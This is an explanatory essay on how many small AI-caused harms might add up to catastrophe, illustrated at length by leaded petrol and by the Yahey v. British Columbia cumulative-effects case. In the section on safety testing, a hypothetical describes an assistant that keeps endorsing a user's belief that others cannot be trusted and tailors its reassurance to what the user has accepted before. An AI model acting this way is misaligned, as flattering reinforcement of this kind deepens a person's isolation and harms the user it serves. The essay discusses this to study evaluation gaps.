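# Accumulating small harms as a path to AI catastrophe

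## What it means for small harms to add up to a catastrophe

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control or someone using AI to engineer and release a deadly virus. A smaller body of work describes a slower route, in which AI causes many kinds of modest harm, spread over many people and years. Together, these harms could weaken a society so much that a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

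Suppose a storm cuts off a country's electricity for two weeks. Countries have lived through worse. But suppose that over the previous fifteen years, so many official announcements had turned out to be fake that people stopped believing any of them, and hospital staff had forgotten how to work without software. Neither change killed anyone or stayed in the news for long. When the storm comes, half the population ignores the evacuation order, and hospital staff cannot run the wards using paper records. This would still fall well short of the end of civilisation, because neighbouring countries would send help. Most of the disagreement is about the further assumptions needed to get from such a disaster to a collapse that nobody anywhere can reverse.

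*Diffuse harm* is harm spread so thinly over people, places or time that no single instance looks serious. *Resilience* is a system's ability to absorb a shock and recover. A *triggering event* is a shock that a society would have survived if it had not already been weakened.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* counts three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian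 regime might take control of the whole world and never lose it. Because the loss must be permanent, a depression or the fall of an empire does not qualify if people rebuild afterwards.

Ord has in mind "a single decisive event", not a series of smaller events that do great damage only in combination. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this passage as typical of the usual view of AI risk, in which the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event (the *decisive pathway*). Kasirzadeh's alternative, the *accumulative hypothesis*, is that smaller AI-caused disruptions can build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but together change the climate.

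The two views overlap. Ord's list already includes unrecoverable collapse, which more or less by definition has a last moment when recovery was still possible. Ord also considers slow processes, and Kasirzadeh cites his description of climate change as the sum of small effects from everybody's choices. The views differ mainly on which part of the process explains the outcome, and therefore on what people should try to prevent. Stopping the triggering event would prevent a decisive catastrophe but only delay an accumulative one until the next trigger.

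Greaves considers a related puzzle about causes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and through a chain of accidents nobody could have foreseen, this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. The puzzle is whether the kind act was an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that one way to avoid saying it was is to count only causal chains that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. By that standard, the years of weakening are a better candidate than the storm for the cause of the collapse, because a flood or a bank failure would have triggered it just as well. This holds only if the society really was that fragile, which the accumulative hypothesis has to establish.

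### The tyranny of small decisions

The idea that small acts can add up to a large result nobody chose is much older than AI. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells Kahn's main example, the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in every season. On most days people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. The railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, and people who had chosen not to ride the train were dismayed to lose it.

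Kahn's explanation is about the size of the choices. Each traveller decides about one trip, while the railway adds up the trips to decide about the whole line. When the market combines the small choices of a hundred customers into a large outcome, nobody has asked those customers about that outcome, and they might have rejected it.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the argument to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. No one planned this. Owners and local officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, without anyone addressing whether the coast should keep its marshes. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve them, though that is a guess. He proposed making some people responsible for looking at whole systems, but was pessimistic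 about the chances because both politics and academic science reward people for solving small, specific problems.

Much AI use follows the same pattern. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a public forum makes a sensible choice about one question, but programmers never decide together whether the forum should survive. Kahn's argument shows only that we can't tell whether the combined effect is good or bad from the fact that each choice was reasonable, and Ithaca might have been better off with its cars.

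### Four different things that people call accumulation

Some harms affect many people but do no lasting damage. If a navigation app sends a million drivers on a pointless two-minute detour, it wastes nearly four years of human time, but nobody is worse off the next morning. The large total is a reason to fix the app, but not to expect a larger total later or to think that society has become more fragile.

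Other harms persist and build up. A drained marsh stays drained, so each conversion adds to the last. Whether a harm persists can matter far more than its size. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot made a person 0.1 per cent less likely to check a claim, a change too small to detect in a single conversation. If the effect lasted, then after a thousand conversations (less than a year, at three a day) the person would be only about 37 per cent as likely to check a claim as they were at the start (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If it wore off overnight, they would end the year about where they started. The numbers are made up, but any forecast of slow harm from AI depends on an assumption about how long the harm lasts, and that is often the assumption with the least evidence behind it.

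One harm can also change the effect of another. Odum describes how people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water in the Florida Everglades. Together these reduced the flow of surface water, which made droughts more severe and fires unnaturally hot. A drought that the wetland could once have withstood did more damage because of the canals.

Finally, a build-up may cross a *threshold*, a level of accumulated change beyond which a system shifts abruptly or fails. Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, distinguishes this from two more gradual patterns, one in which each addition does the same damage as the last and one in which each does more. With a threshold, the additions have no apparent effect for a long time, and then change comes fast. Odum later studied such shifts on the Virginia coast, where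 the relative sea level rises by about two millimetres a year. According to the LTER Network's *A tribute to the late Virginia Coast Reserve LTER principal investigator*, he concluded that normal disturbances usually determine when one type of ecosystem replaces another, but are only the trigger, not the fundamental cause. The accumulative hypothesis applies the same idea to civilisation. Ecologists can observe salt marshes changing repeatedly, but nobody has observed a global society crossing such a threshold, and there may not be one.

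Environmental planners use the term *cumulative effect* for the combined change caused by many past, present and expected activities. They estimate it with a *cumulative effects assessment*, which tracks a *valued component*, meaning something people care about, such as a caribou herd or, in the case of AI, public knowledge. A *stressor* is an activity or exposure that worsens the component's condition, and the *baseline* is the earlier condition against which planners measure the change.

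Two stressors acting at once can combine in three ways. Suppose a lake has 1,000 trout. Over a summer, warm water alone would kill 100 of them, and a pesticide alone would kill 200. If both together kill 300, the effects are *additive*. If warmth makes the fish more sensitive to the pesticide and 450 die, the effects are *synergistic*, or greater than the sum. If 220 die, perhaps because some sickly fish would have died from either stressor alone, the effects are *antagonistic*, or smaller than the sum.

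Adding the deaths from each stressor can overcount, because a fish can die only once. If the pesticide kills 200 and the warmth then kills a tenth of the remaining 800, the total is 280, with no interaction between the stressors. A count of 290 would therefore be antagonistic compared with the simple sum of 300, but slightly synergistic compared with independent action. Anyone who reports that two harms reinforce each other therefore has to say what total they expected without reinforcement.

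Writers on AI risk mostly discuss harms that make each other worse, but harms can also offset each other. For example, people who have stopped trusting videos in general may be harder to fool with a fake video.

### Slow violence

Kahn and Odum explain how a society can reach an outcome it never chose, but they say less about why people fail to react once the damage is under way. To explain that, writers on AI have borrowed the idea of *slow violence* from the literary scholar Rob Nixon. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), Nixon defines it as harm that happens gradually and out of sight, "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across ...", which people typically do not regard as violence at all. His examples include climate change, deforestation and the toxic remains of wars.

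Nixon gives several reasons why such harm goes unseen. News media favour spectacle, which slow poisoning lacks. Injuries can appear generations after their cause, when people have forgotten the cause and no one is counting the casualties, which also makes it hard to win compensation in court. Politicians face elections every two or four years and get little credit for preventing a disaster decades away. And the victims are mainly poor people, whom the media and governments already tended to ignore.

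A slow harm can begin with spectacular events. The United States carried out sixty-seven nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Nixon writes that well into the 1980s, women there were still giving birth to babies so badly deformed that they lived only a few hours, and by then Americans had largely forgotten the tests.

Teo, in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies the idea to the law. Most researchers on AI and human rights ask whether a system violates a particular right, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. Teo examines the assumptions behind those rights, including that they give an individual some means of holding the powerful to account. A person who cannot understand how an AI system harmed them, or find anyone answerable for it, has little use for a right they still formally hold. Teo also argues that AI is undermining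 the original reasons for rights such as privacy, free expression and freedom of thought, and that even broad readings of human dignity, the usual foundation for all of them, do not cover some of the new problems. The argument is conceptual and describes how the foundations of human rights could erode without any court recording a violation, but it does not establish how fast that is happening.

### Why safety tests can miss it

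A common safety test gives a model a prompt and scores the reply. Similarly, incident reporting needs an identifiable event to investigate. Both are good at catching a leaked password or instructions for making a weapon.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a hypothetical case that both would miss. A person keeps asking an assistant whether some quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads one reply alone will find nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and tailors its reassurance to what the person has accepted before. Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for the general mistake of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because assessments concentrate on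 vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents.

They trace the mistake partly to visibility, since a dangerous answer can be quoted in a report but a slow loss of confidence leaves no text to quote. The cause is even harder to establish. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be isolating them, they may have turned to it because they were already alone, or both. Measurement is also difficult, because an average over all users can hide a group who are doing badly, yet a researcher who divides the data into enough groups will find one that seems to be doing badly by chance.

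Other recent papers reach much the same conclusion. *Affective AI Safety*, a classification of emotional harms published in 2026, distinguishes harm caused by a single reply, which content moderation mostly covers, from harm caused by prolonged exposure, where there may be no output to flag. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for their users' well-being, argues that tests asking people which of two answers they prefer measure how good an answer seems now and reveal little about later regret or over-reliance. It refers to families who describe weeks of mounting dependence, lost sleep and withdrawal, sometimes ending in an emergency, and who rarely describe a single disastrous reply. These accounts show that serious cases can develop this way, but not how common they are or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

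Longer tests of the model would still miss harms that can arise from how a product's parts interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine a workplace support chatbot. An employee tells it they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. Each part might pass its own test. Different companies often run the different parts, so typically nobody can see the whole chain.

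None of this is evidence that slow harm is occurring, since a clean test result is compatible with either hidden damage or no damage. Li and colleagues point out that some changes in users are good, citing studies in which AI companions briefly relieved loneliness. They want researchers to specify what would count as harm and then examine whether AI use produces it. Otherwise, someone who believes in accumulating harm could dismiss every reassuring result as a failure of the tests to detect it.

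For any particular AI harm, then, there are three questions to answer:

1. Does AI cause it? People who use AI heavily may differ from other people to begin with, and some declines started before the technology arrived.
2. Does it persist, or grow with exposure? If people recover as soon as they stop, the harm is closer to the pointless detour than to the drained marsh.
3. Does it make other harms worse, or reduce the ability to recover? A harm can be real, lasting and large and still leave a society just as able to get through the storm.

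## Leaded petrol: measuring a harm too small to see in one person

For most of the twentieth century, oil companies added lead to nearly all the petrol they sold, and almost everyone living near traffic absorbed some of it. Very few of them felt ill. Researchers took about fifty years to produce good evidence that ordinary exposure was lowering children's IQ, typically by a few points each. Lead is now among the most thoroughly studied pollutants, which makes it a good example of how researchers measure a diffuse harm.

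### Why ordinary exposure looked safe

Lead compounds stop fuel from igniting too early ("knocking"), which allows more efficient engines. American companies began adding them to petrol in 1923. The concentrated additive was obviously dangerous. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions. But drivers and pedestrians took in only traces. A committee convened by the US Surgeon General warned in 1926 that wider use might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" and asked for more research. *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure* (Rice, 1990) recounts that the car and oil industries prevailed and nobody collected further data.

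Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked on behalf of the lead industry, argued that sales should continue unless critics could demonstrate actual harm. Harm was hard to demonstrate because doctors recognised lead poisoning by symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, these typically become visible in children at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) or more, and American health authorities once used the same figure as their threshold for concern. A child at 20 µg/dL therefore counted as healthy, and millions of such children seemed to show that leaded petrol was safe. The argument was circular, since a definition based on severe symptoms ruled out finding cases at ordinary levels. Manufacturers were still using a version of it in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit,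 1976), where they argued that regulators needed proof of actual harm, and that the harm had to come from petrol lead alone.

Researchers also lacked an unexposed group for comparison. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 per cent of young American children in a national survey from 1976 to 1980 had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL. The estimated level before industrialisation was 0.016 µg/dL, about 300 times lower than that threshold. Average IQ scores could not reveal the problem either, because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100. If every child lost five points, the average on the next edition of the test would still be 100.

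### Lead in children's teeth

In the early 1970s Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with psychiatric training, wondered how many struggling children at a Philadelphia clinic had undiagnosed lead poisoning. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes how he investigated. A blood test reveals only recent exposure. Bone stores lead for much longer, but he could not cut samples from healthy children. Milk teeth also store lead, and children shed them anyway. In a first test on 109 teeth, those from inner-city clinics contained on average nearly five times as much lead as those from the suburbs.

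Needleman and his colleagues then collected teeth from first- and second-grade pupils in two Massachusetts towns. Teachers rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, answering questions such as whether the child was easily distracted. For detailed testing, the team compared children from the two extremes, 58 with at least 27 parts per million of lead in their dentine (the hard tissue under the enamel) and 100 with less than 5.1. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) reported that the high-lead group did significantly worse on an IQ test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Among all 2,146 children, poor behaviour ratings became more common as tooth lead rose.

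Comparing extremes makes an effect easier to detect in a small sample, but gives only a rough idea of how much damage each extra unit of lead does. The lead industry attacked Needleman's work, and he was accused of scientific misconduct. The Pump Handle, which strongly supports him, calls the accusations trumped-up. Rice notes that other teams found similar behaviour patterns in British and Greek children, which is a better reason to trust the result.

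### The problem of confounding

The more serious objection was that poverty might explain the lower IQ scores attributed to lead. Poor families were more likely to live in old houses with flaking lead paint, and their children tend to score lower on IQ tests for other reasons too. Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, but if they miss an important one, they will attribute its effects to lead.

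They can also adjust too much. Rice points out that lead may have lowered the mother's IQ or caused the child to be born early. In that case, adjusting for either would remove part of the harm the study is trying to measure. Two kinds of evidence helped with this problem. In a Boston study, richer families tended to live in more urban areas and their children had more lead in their blood, so adjusting for family background made the association with lead stronger. Monkeys dosed with lead in experiments also had similar attention problems, which family income can't explain.

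Many early studies were also too small. Needleman examined the statistical power of 14 of them, and none had more than a 52 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A study that found no effect was therefore weak evidence that lead was harmless.

To measure such a small effect, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Each study had followed children from birth or infancy, measuring their blood lead repeatedly, until they took an IQ test between the ages of about five and ten. The team adjusted for study site, birth weight, the mother's IQ and education, and a score for how stimulating the home was. These adjustments reduced the estimated effect of lead by about two-fifths, so confounding was a problem,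 but more than half of the association remained.

The relationship they found was a curve:

change in IQ = −2.70 × ln(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead)

Under this formula, every doubling of blood lead lowers the score by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 10 to 20. The first few micrograms therefore do the most damage per unit. A rise from 2.4 to 10 means a loss of 3.9 points, while a rise from 20 to 30 means a loss of only 1.1. From 2.4 to 30, the loss was 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4). Leaving out any one of the seven studies changed the result little.

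Critics have focused on the low end of the curve. *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ* (2020) reanalysed the same seven studies and concluded that, below 5 µg/dL, the effect of confounders could match or at least obscure the reported effect of lead. Another reanalysis found small errors in the original work but largely supported its conclusions, including an association at low levels. The dispute matters most for today's children, but it also affects estimates for the past. For a child who reached 20 µg/dL, the formula gives a loss of 5.7 IQ points relative to a child at 2.4 µg/dL, and about two of those points come from the range below 5 µg/dL.

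### From 1,333 children to a whole country

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used this curve to estimate the total loss among Americans alive in 2015. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took blood measurements from national surveys of 11,616 children under five, carried out between 1976 and 2016.
2. No national measurements existed for earlier years. They worked out how closely children's blood lead had followed the consumption of leaded petrol from 1976 to 1993, and used that relationship to estimate blood lead from 1940 to 1975.
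3. They multiplied the estimates for each birth year by the number of people born that year who were still alive.
4. They converted each level of exposure into lost IQ points, using figures derived from Lanphear's curve, and added up the results.

The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. More than 170 million people, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as young children.

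These losses are modelled, because nobody tested all 318 million people or knows what they would have scored without lead. The paper gives the total as 824,097,690, which is far more precise than the method allows. Scaling the total in proportion to Lanphear's confidence interval gives a range of about 500 million to 1.1 billion, without accounting for doubts about confounding or about blood lead before 1976. The total also includes some losses from lead in paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period.

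Most of the damage seems to last. In a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, cited by McFarland and colleagues, children with more lead in their blood had fallen slightly in social status by midlife, and IQ loss explained about 40 per cent of the association. McFarland and colleagues project that in 2030, more than three decades after the US ban, Americans will still be missing 709 million IQ points. The total shrinks mainly because the people who were exposed die.

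### What a five-point shift does

Doctors often describe a loss of a few points as "clinically insignificant". Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that this is a judgement about one child, not about a population.

IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70, about where doctors begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3 per cent of people score lower. If everyone lost five points, the mean would be 95, a score of 70 would be only 1.67 standard deviations below it, and about 4.8 per cent of people would score lower. A loss that a parent would be unlikely to notice would more than double the number of people below 70. Among the 20.8 million Americans in the 1966 to 1970 group, that would be about 520,000 additional people. The share scoring above 130 would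 fall from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount, which may be wrong. Rice cites data from Needleman in which a six-point difference went with four times as many children scoring below 80. If every child had lost six points, the share would only have roughly doubled, from 9.1 to 17.5 per cent. The larger increase could be due to chance, or lead may have hurt some children much more than others. In either case, the average alone is a poor guide to how many people a diffuse harm pushes into serious difficulty.

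The average is also a poor guide to who was harmed. No test can show whether someone who scores 68 would have scored 73 without lead. This is one reason victims of slow violence so rarely win claims for compensation. The calculation also magnifies errors. If confounding had created a false five-point difference, it would wrongly count half a million people as victims, so the average has to be right before anyone calculates the effect at the extremes.

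### How the phase-out happened

The United States began removing lead from petrol before most of this evidence existed, partly because lead stops catalytic converters from working properly. Car makers were about to introduce these devices to clean exhaust gases. From July 1974, regulations required busy petrol stations to sell an unleaded grade. According to a court ruling published by Justia, refining petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive.

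The health rules were more contentious. A 1970 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, and other companies sued. A panel of judges at first sided with the companies. According to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the panel wanted evidence that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this amount was itself a significant hazard.

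The full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 1976 by five votes to four. People also absorb lead from food and paint, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell where it came from. The court concluded that the "effect of any one source is meaningful only in cumulative terms," so the EPA could consider petrol lead on top of everything else. The majority also held that "endanger" did not require proof of actual harm. Needleman published his study of teeth three years later. Under the panel's standard, the EPA might have had to wait for it, and possibly for the arguments about confounding that followed.

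The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol in 1996. Shanghai began phasing it out in 1997, and within a year the share of the city's children with blood lead levels above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, as DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

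### Limits of the comparison

Lead was much easier to study than most diffuse harms. It is a single substance, and researchers could measure exposure from a child's body without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. This let them compare children by dose. Without such a biological marker, they could hardly have separated the effect of lead from that of living in a poor neighbourhood, and even with it they argued about confounding for decades. AI use leaves no such trace in the body, and it is unclear what would count as a dose. Companies have logs, but two people who spend the same number of hours with a chatbot may have completely different conversations, and the chatbot itself may change several times a year.

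The remedy was unusually simple too. Refiners could make petrol without lead at modest cost, and children's exposure fell quickly once they did. Few people would have missed the additive, but many value the AI products that might be harming them.

Lead did not cause a collapse. The Americans with the largest estimated losses grew up in a country that kept getting richer, and performance on IQ tests improved over much of the century, presumably because other changes such as better schooling outweighed the effect of lead. A society can evidently absorb an enormous diffuse harm without coming close to failure. Whether lead made the United States any worse at coping with shocks is a separate question, and adding up lost IQ points does not answer it. Neither does adding up psychiatric symptoms, as McFarland and colleagues have since done with the same method (Duke Today, *20th century lead exposure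 damaged American mental health*, 2024).

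## Industrial development in northeast British Columbia: assessing projects one at a time

In northeast British Columbia, thousands of separate projects gradually changed the land where the Blueberry River First Nations ("Blueberry") hunted. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the wells, roads, dams and logged areas had together infringed Blueberry's treaty rights. Unlike leaded petrol, these projects had no common ingredient that an agency could ban. Environmental planners use cumulative effects assessment for such problems, and the provincial government argued in court that it was already taking cumulative effects into account.

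### A promise that became harder to keep

Blueberry's ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protected their right to hunt, trap and fish, except on land that the government had "taken up" for settlement, mining, logging or other purposes. The government's negotiators also promised that people would be as free to hunt and fish afterwards as if they had never signed. The government could take land and still keep this promise while there were only a few farms and mines, but an Alberta judge, whom the court quoted, observed that the promise became harder to keep as development increased.

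The area in the case covers about four million hectares, roughly the size of Switzerland. By January 2016, government records listed 19,974 oil and gas wells there, though not all had been drilled. Loggers had cut about 195,000 hectares since 1950, and exploration crews had cleared long strips of forest, called seismic lines, to search for oil and gas. Less than 14 per cent of the area was still intact forest, compared with about 60 per cent of the whole province.

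The development had benefits. Oil and gas royalties brought the province between $100 million and $175 million in a typical year, which helped pay for schools and health care. Blueberry received over $18 million between 2006 and 2013 under agreements with the province. Blueberry ended those agreements, largely because it thought the province was not responding to its concerns about cumulative effects.

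### How much land was disturbed

Industrial sites covered 13 per cent of the area in 2016, but 73 per cent of the land was within 250 metres of one and 84 per cent was within 500 metres. The difference is large because roads, pipelines and seismic lines are long and thin. A road 10 metres wide and 100 kilometres long covers one square kilometre, but about 51 square kilometres of land are within 250 metres of it.

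In a newer dataset, from September 2018, the figures were 85 per cent within 250 metres and 91 per cent within 500. The change from 2016 may exaggerate the pace of development, because the newer data also included trails, recreation sites and communities. The court thought its conclusions would be the same with either set of numbers.

The province objected that the data included projects that companies had permission to build but had not built. It also pointed out that people can hunt in a logged area and that being near a road does not make land useless. The second objection has some merit, since these percentages measure how close land is to industry, not how much harm industry does. Witnesses provided the evidence of harm. Wildlife experts testified that caribou and moose had declined, mainly or partly because of human disturbance. Blueberry members described clear-cut traplines (the routes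 where families set their traps), the smell of sour gas and the drone of compressors, and said they had to travel further to find animals.

### Why no single permit was at fault

Most earlier treaty cases had concerned one permit or one regulation, but Blueberry did not claim that any particular well or road had broken the treaty. The province replied that it would break the treaty only if it took so much land that no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap remained, and it listed places where members still did these things. When Blueberry's chief testified that industry had ended his family's peaceful enjoyment of 80 per cent of its trapline, the province argued that the family could still peacefully enjoy the other 20 per cent.

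The court asked whether development had significantly diminished Blueberry's way of life, compared with what the treaty had promised. It rejected a test based on whether any uses remained, because people could then sue only once nobody could exercise the right, when it would be too late for a judge to do much. Under the court's test, the total effect of development mattered, and one permit would rarely breach the treaty by itself.

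The court also examined how officials had allowed the total to grow. A company first needed a *tenure*, which gave it rights to the oil or gas underground, and then a permit to clear land and drill. The ministry that sold tenures reasoned that selling underground rights did not disturb the surface, so the permitting agency could deal with treaty rights later. Officials at the permitting agency took a tenure to mean that the government had already judged the area suitable for development. Each office overestimated how much the other considered treaty rights and cumulative effects. When Blueberry wrote to ask about the combined impact, it received template replies, some of which directed it to other offices.

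### How to assess a cumulative effect

Canadian federal guidance divided the assessment of cumulative effects into five stages: scoping, analysis, mitigation, judging significance and follow-up. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) outlines all five but concentrates on the first two. Canada has since replaced that Act. In practice, a full assessment involves eight tasks.

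Assessors begin by choosing valued components. British Columbia chose forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose for the whole province, and added "peaceful enjoyment" in the northeast. This choice largely determines what the assessment can find, so the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency warned assessors not to drop a component just because data on it were hard to get. They could instead use data from a comparable place, collect new data or rely on local knowledge, as long as they recorded the uncertainty.

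Next they set boundaries in space and time. For caribou, the sensible boundary is the herd's range, which may extend far beyond any one project. The results also depend on the size of the units inside the boundary. One expert in the Yahey trial divided the area into squares five kilometres wide and found that 91 per cent contained an oil or gas site, pipeline or seismic line. The province's expert used smaller squares and got 56 per cent. Both figures were correct, and they differed because a larger square is more likely to contain at least one of these features.

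They also need a baseline. The province pointed out that, by one measure, logging and other changes had affected 3.6 per cent of Blueberry's area, compared with 8.7 per cent of British Columbia as a whole, which made Blueberry's area look lightly used. But a much smaller share of Blueberry's area was still intact forest. The affected land was equal to roughly 26 per cent of the remaining intact forest there, compared with about 15 per cent across the province.

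The next task is to list every past, present and foreseeable stressor. In northeast British Columbia, departments kept separate records, so anyone counting the roads could miss some and count others twice. Officials and First Nations spent about a year working with a contractor to combine the records into one map. The province later questioned the map's quality in court, though its own witnesses called it the best available.

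Then assessors trace the pathways, some of them indirect, from each stressor to the valued component. A seismic line, for example, may remove little caribou habitat but give wolves an easy route to the caribou. One study found that wolves moved 23 per cent less in summer along lines where the plants had grown taller than a metre. Assessors can use these pathways to identify which repairs would help, but a court may not need to know the full mechanism. The court did not determine how much of the moose decline came from predators, hunters, starvation or animals moving away, because industrial disturbance contributed to all four.

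The sixth task is to compare the total with a threshold. Canada's environment ministry decided that at least 65 per cent of a boreal caribou herd's range should be undisturbed. In the part of Blueberry's area used by one herd, between 79 and 93 per cent of the land was already disturbed by 2010. Leaving 65 per cent undisturbed gives a herd a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. Herds do not suddenly collapse below that level, and a government willing to accept less risk would have set a higher one.

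Finally, someone has to be responsible for reducing the total, and someone has to monitor whether the predictions were right and the repairs worked. In British Columbia, for example, officials classed some old well sites as "restored", but photographs of one showed something closer to a field than to the previous habitat.

### Why assessments so often find nothing

Noble quotes a warning from Duinker and Greig in 2006 that continuing the kind of assessment then common in Canada "may be doing more harm than good". A weak assessment can be worse than none if officials treat its reassuring conclusion as evidence. Six problems recur:

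1. *Assessors look at one project at a time.* The project is the wrong unit if the damage comes from a thousand of them.
2. *The aim is approval.* A company pays for an assessment in order to get a permit, so it has little reason to study effects beyond what the regulator demands.
3. *Nobody knows the thresholds.* Without one, an assessor can report that a total has risen but not that it is too high.
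4. *Cumulative effects are an afterthought.* Assessors often study the project first and then add a short, separate chapter on everything else.
5. *Assessors interpret the idea too narrowly.* They may count only the project's own contribution, or its overlap with a few neighbours, and never ask what condition the herd or river is in.
6. *They handle future projects badly.* They tend to consider only developments that are nearly certain, although a new road or pipeline often makes others more likely.

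Noble gives an extreme example from southwest Saskatchewan, where companies had drilled about 1,500 gas wells in an area of roughly 1,900 square kilometres with rare prairie and sand dunes. Only five of the proposals went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the impacts would not be significant, and none discussed cumulative effects. Detailed assessments were rare by design, because governments reserved them for large or unusual projects. At the time, about 99 per cent of federal assessments in Canada were of the most basic type.

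British Columbia adopted a policy on cumulative effects in 2016. The province had once promised to assess all four of its provincial values by autumn 2015, but by the summer of 2020 it had finished only one, grizzly bears. A forestry official who tried to use the bear assessment found no guidance on how it should affect logging decisions. The manager responsible for the policy told a lawyer that it had not set any thresholds for acceptable change by 2014, and that it never does.

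Companies can also divide a development into parts. The court found that an application might mention only a well pad, even if the company expected to add a processing plant later. Officials consulted Blueberry more fully about the original pad than about the later expansion, so nobody ever properly discussed the whole development.

### The shifting baseline

Even an honest assessor can miss a large loss by measuring each project's effect against the land as it is at the time. Suppose a herd's range starts out undisturbed, and each new project disturbs 5 per cent of the undisturbed land that remains. Every applicant can accurately describe their project's effect as small. But after nine projects only 63 per cent of the range is undisturbed, which is below the caribou threshold, and after twenty only 36 per cent is. The ninth project looks no worse than the first unless the assessor also measures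 the loss against the original range.

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this, which he called *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they underestimated how much had disappeared before then.

At the Yahey trial, the province cited the experiences of two Blueberry members as a sign of continuity. Jerry Davis and Kayden Pyle had each shot his first moose at about the same age and in about the same place, more than 55 years apart. But Davis remembered the earlier landscape and testified at length that it had been destroyed. His memory supplied a baseline that a survey starting in 2010 would have missed. Memories can be selective, and the court gave them weight partly because maps and wildlife data supported them.

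The baseline shows how much the area has changed, but people still have to decide how much change is acceptable. An older baseline is not automatically better. Nobody proposed returning the area to its condition in 1900, and the treaty allowed development.

### The ruling and the 2023 agreement

The court issued four declarations, which are formal statements of the parties' legal position. The first two were that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative impacts, and that too little suitable land remained for Blueberry to exercise its rights meaningfully. The third barred the province from continuing to authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights. The fourth required both sides to negotiate an enforceable way to assess and manage cumulative effects. The court suspended the third declaration for six months to give them time to negotiate. It did not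 cancel existing projects or set its own limit on disturbance.

The province did not appeal. In January 2023, it signed an agreement with Blueberry that capped new land disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year and set up a $200 million restoration fund. The agreement also restricted logging and let development resume under new planning rules. The cap addressed the main gap in the old system because it applies to all oil and gas companies together. Its effect still depends on what they build, because a road affects far more of the surrounding land than a compact site of the same area.

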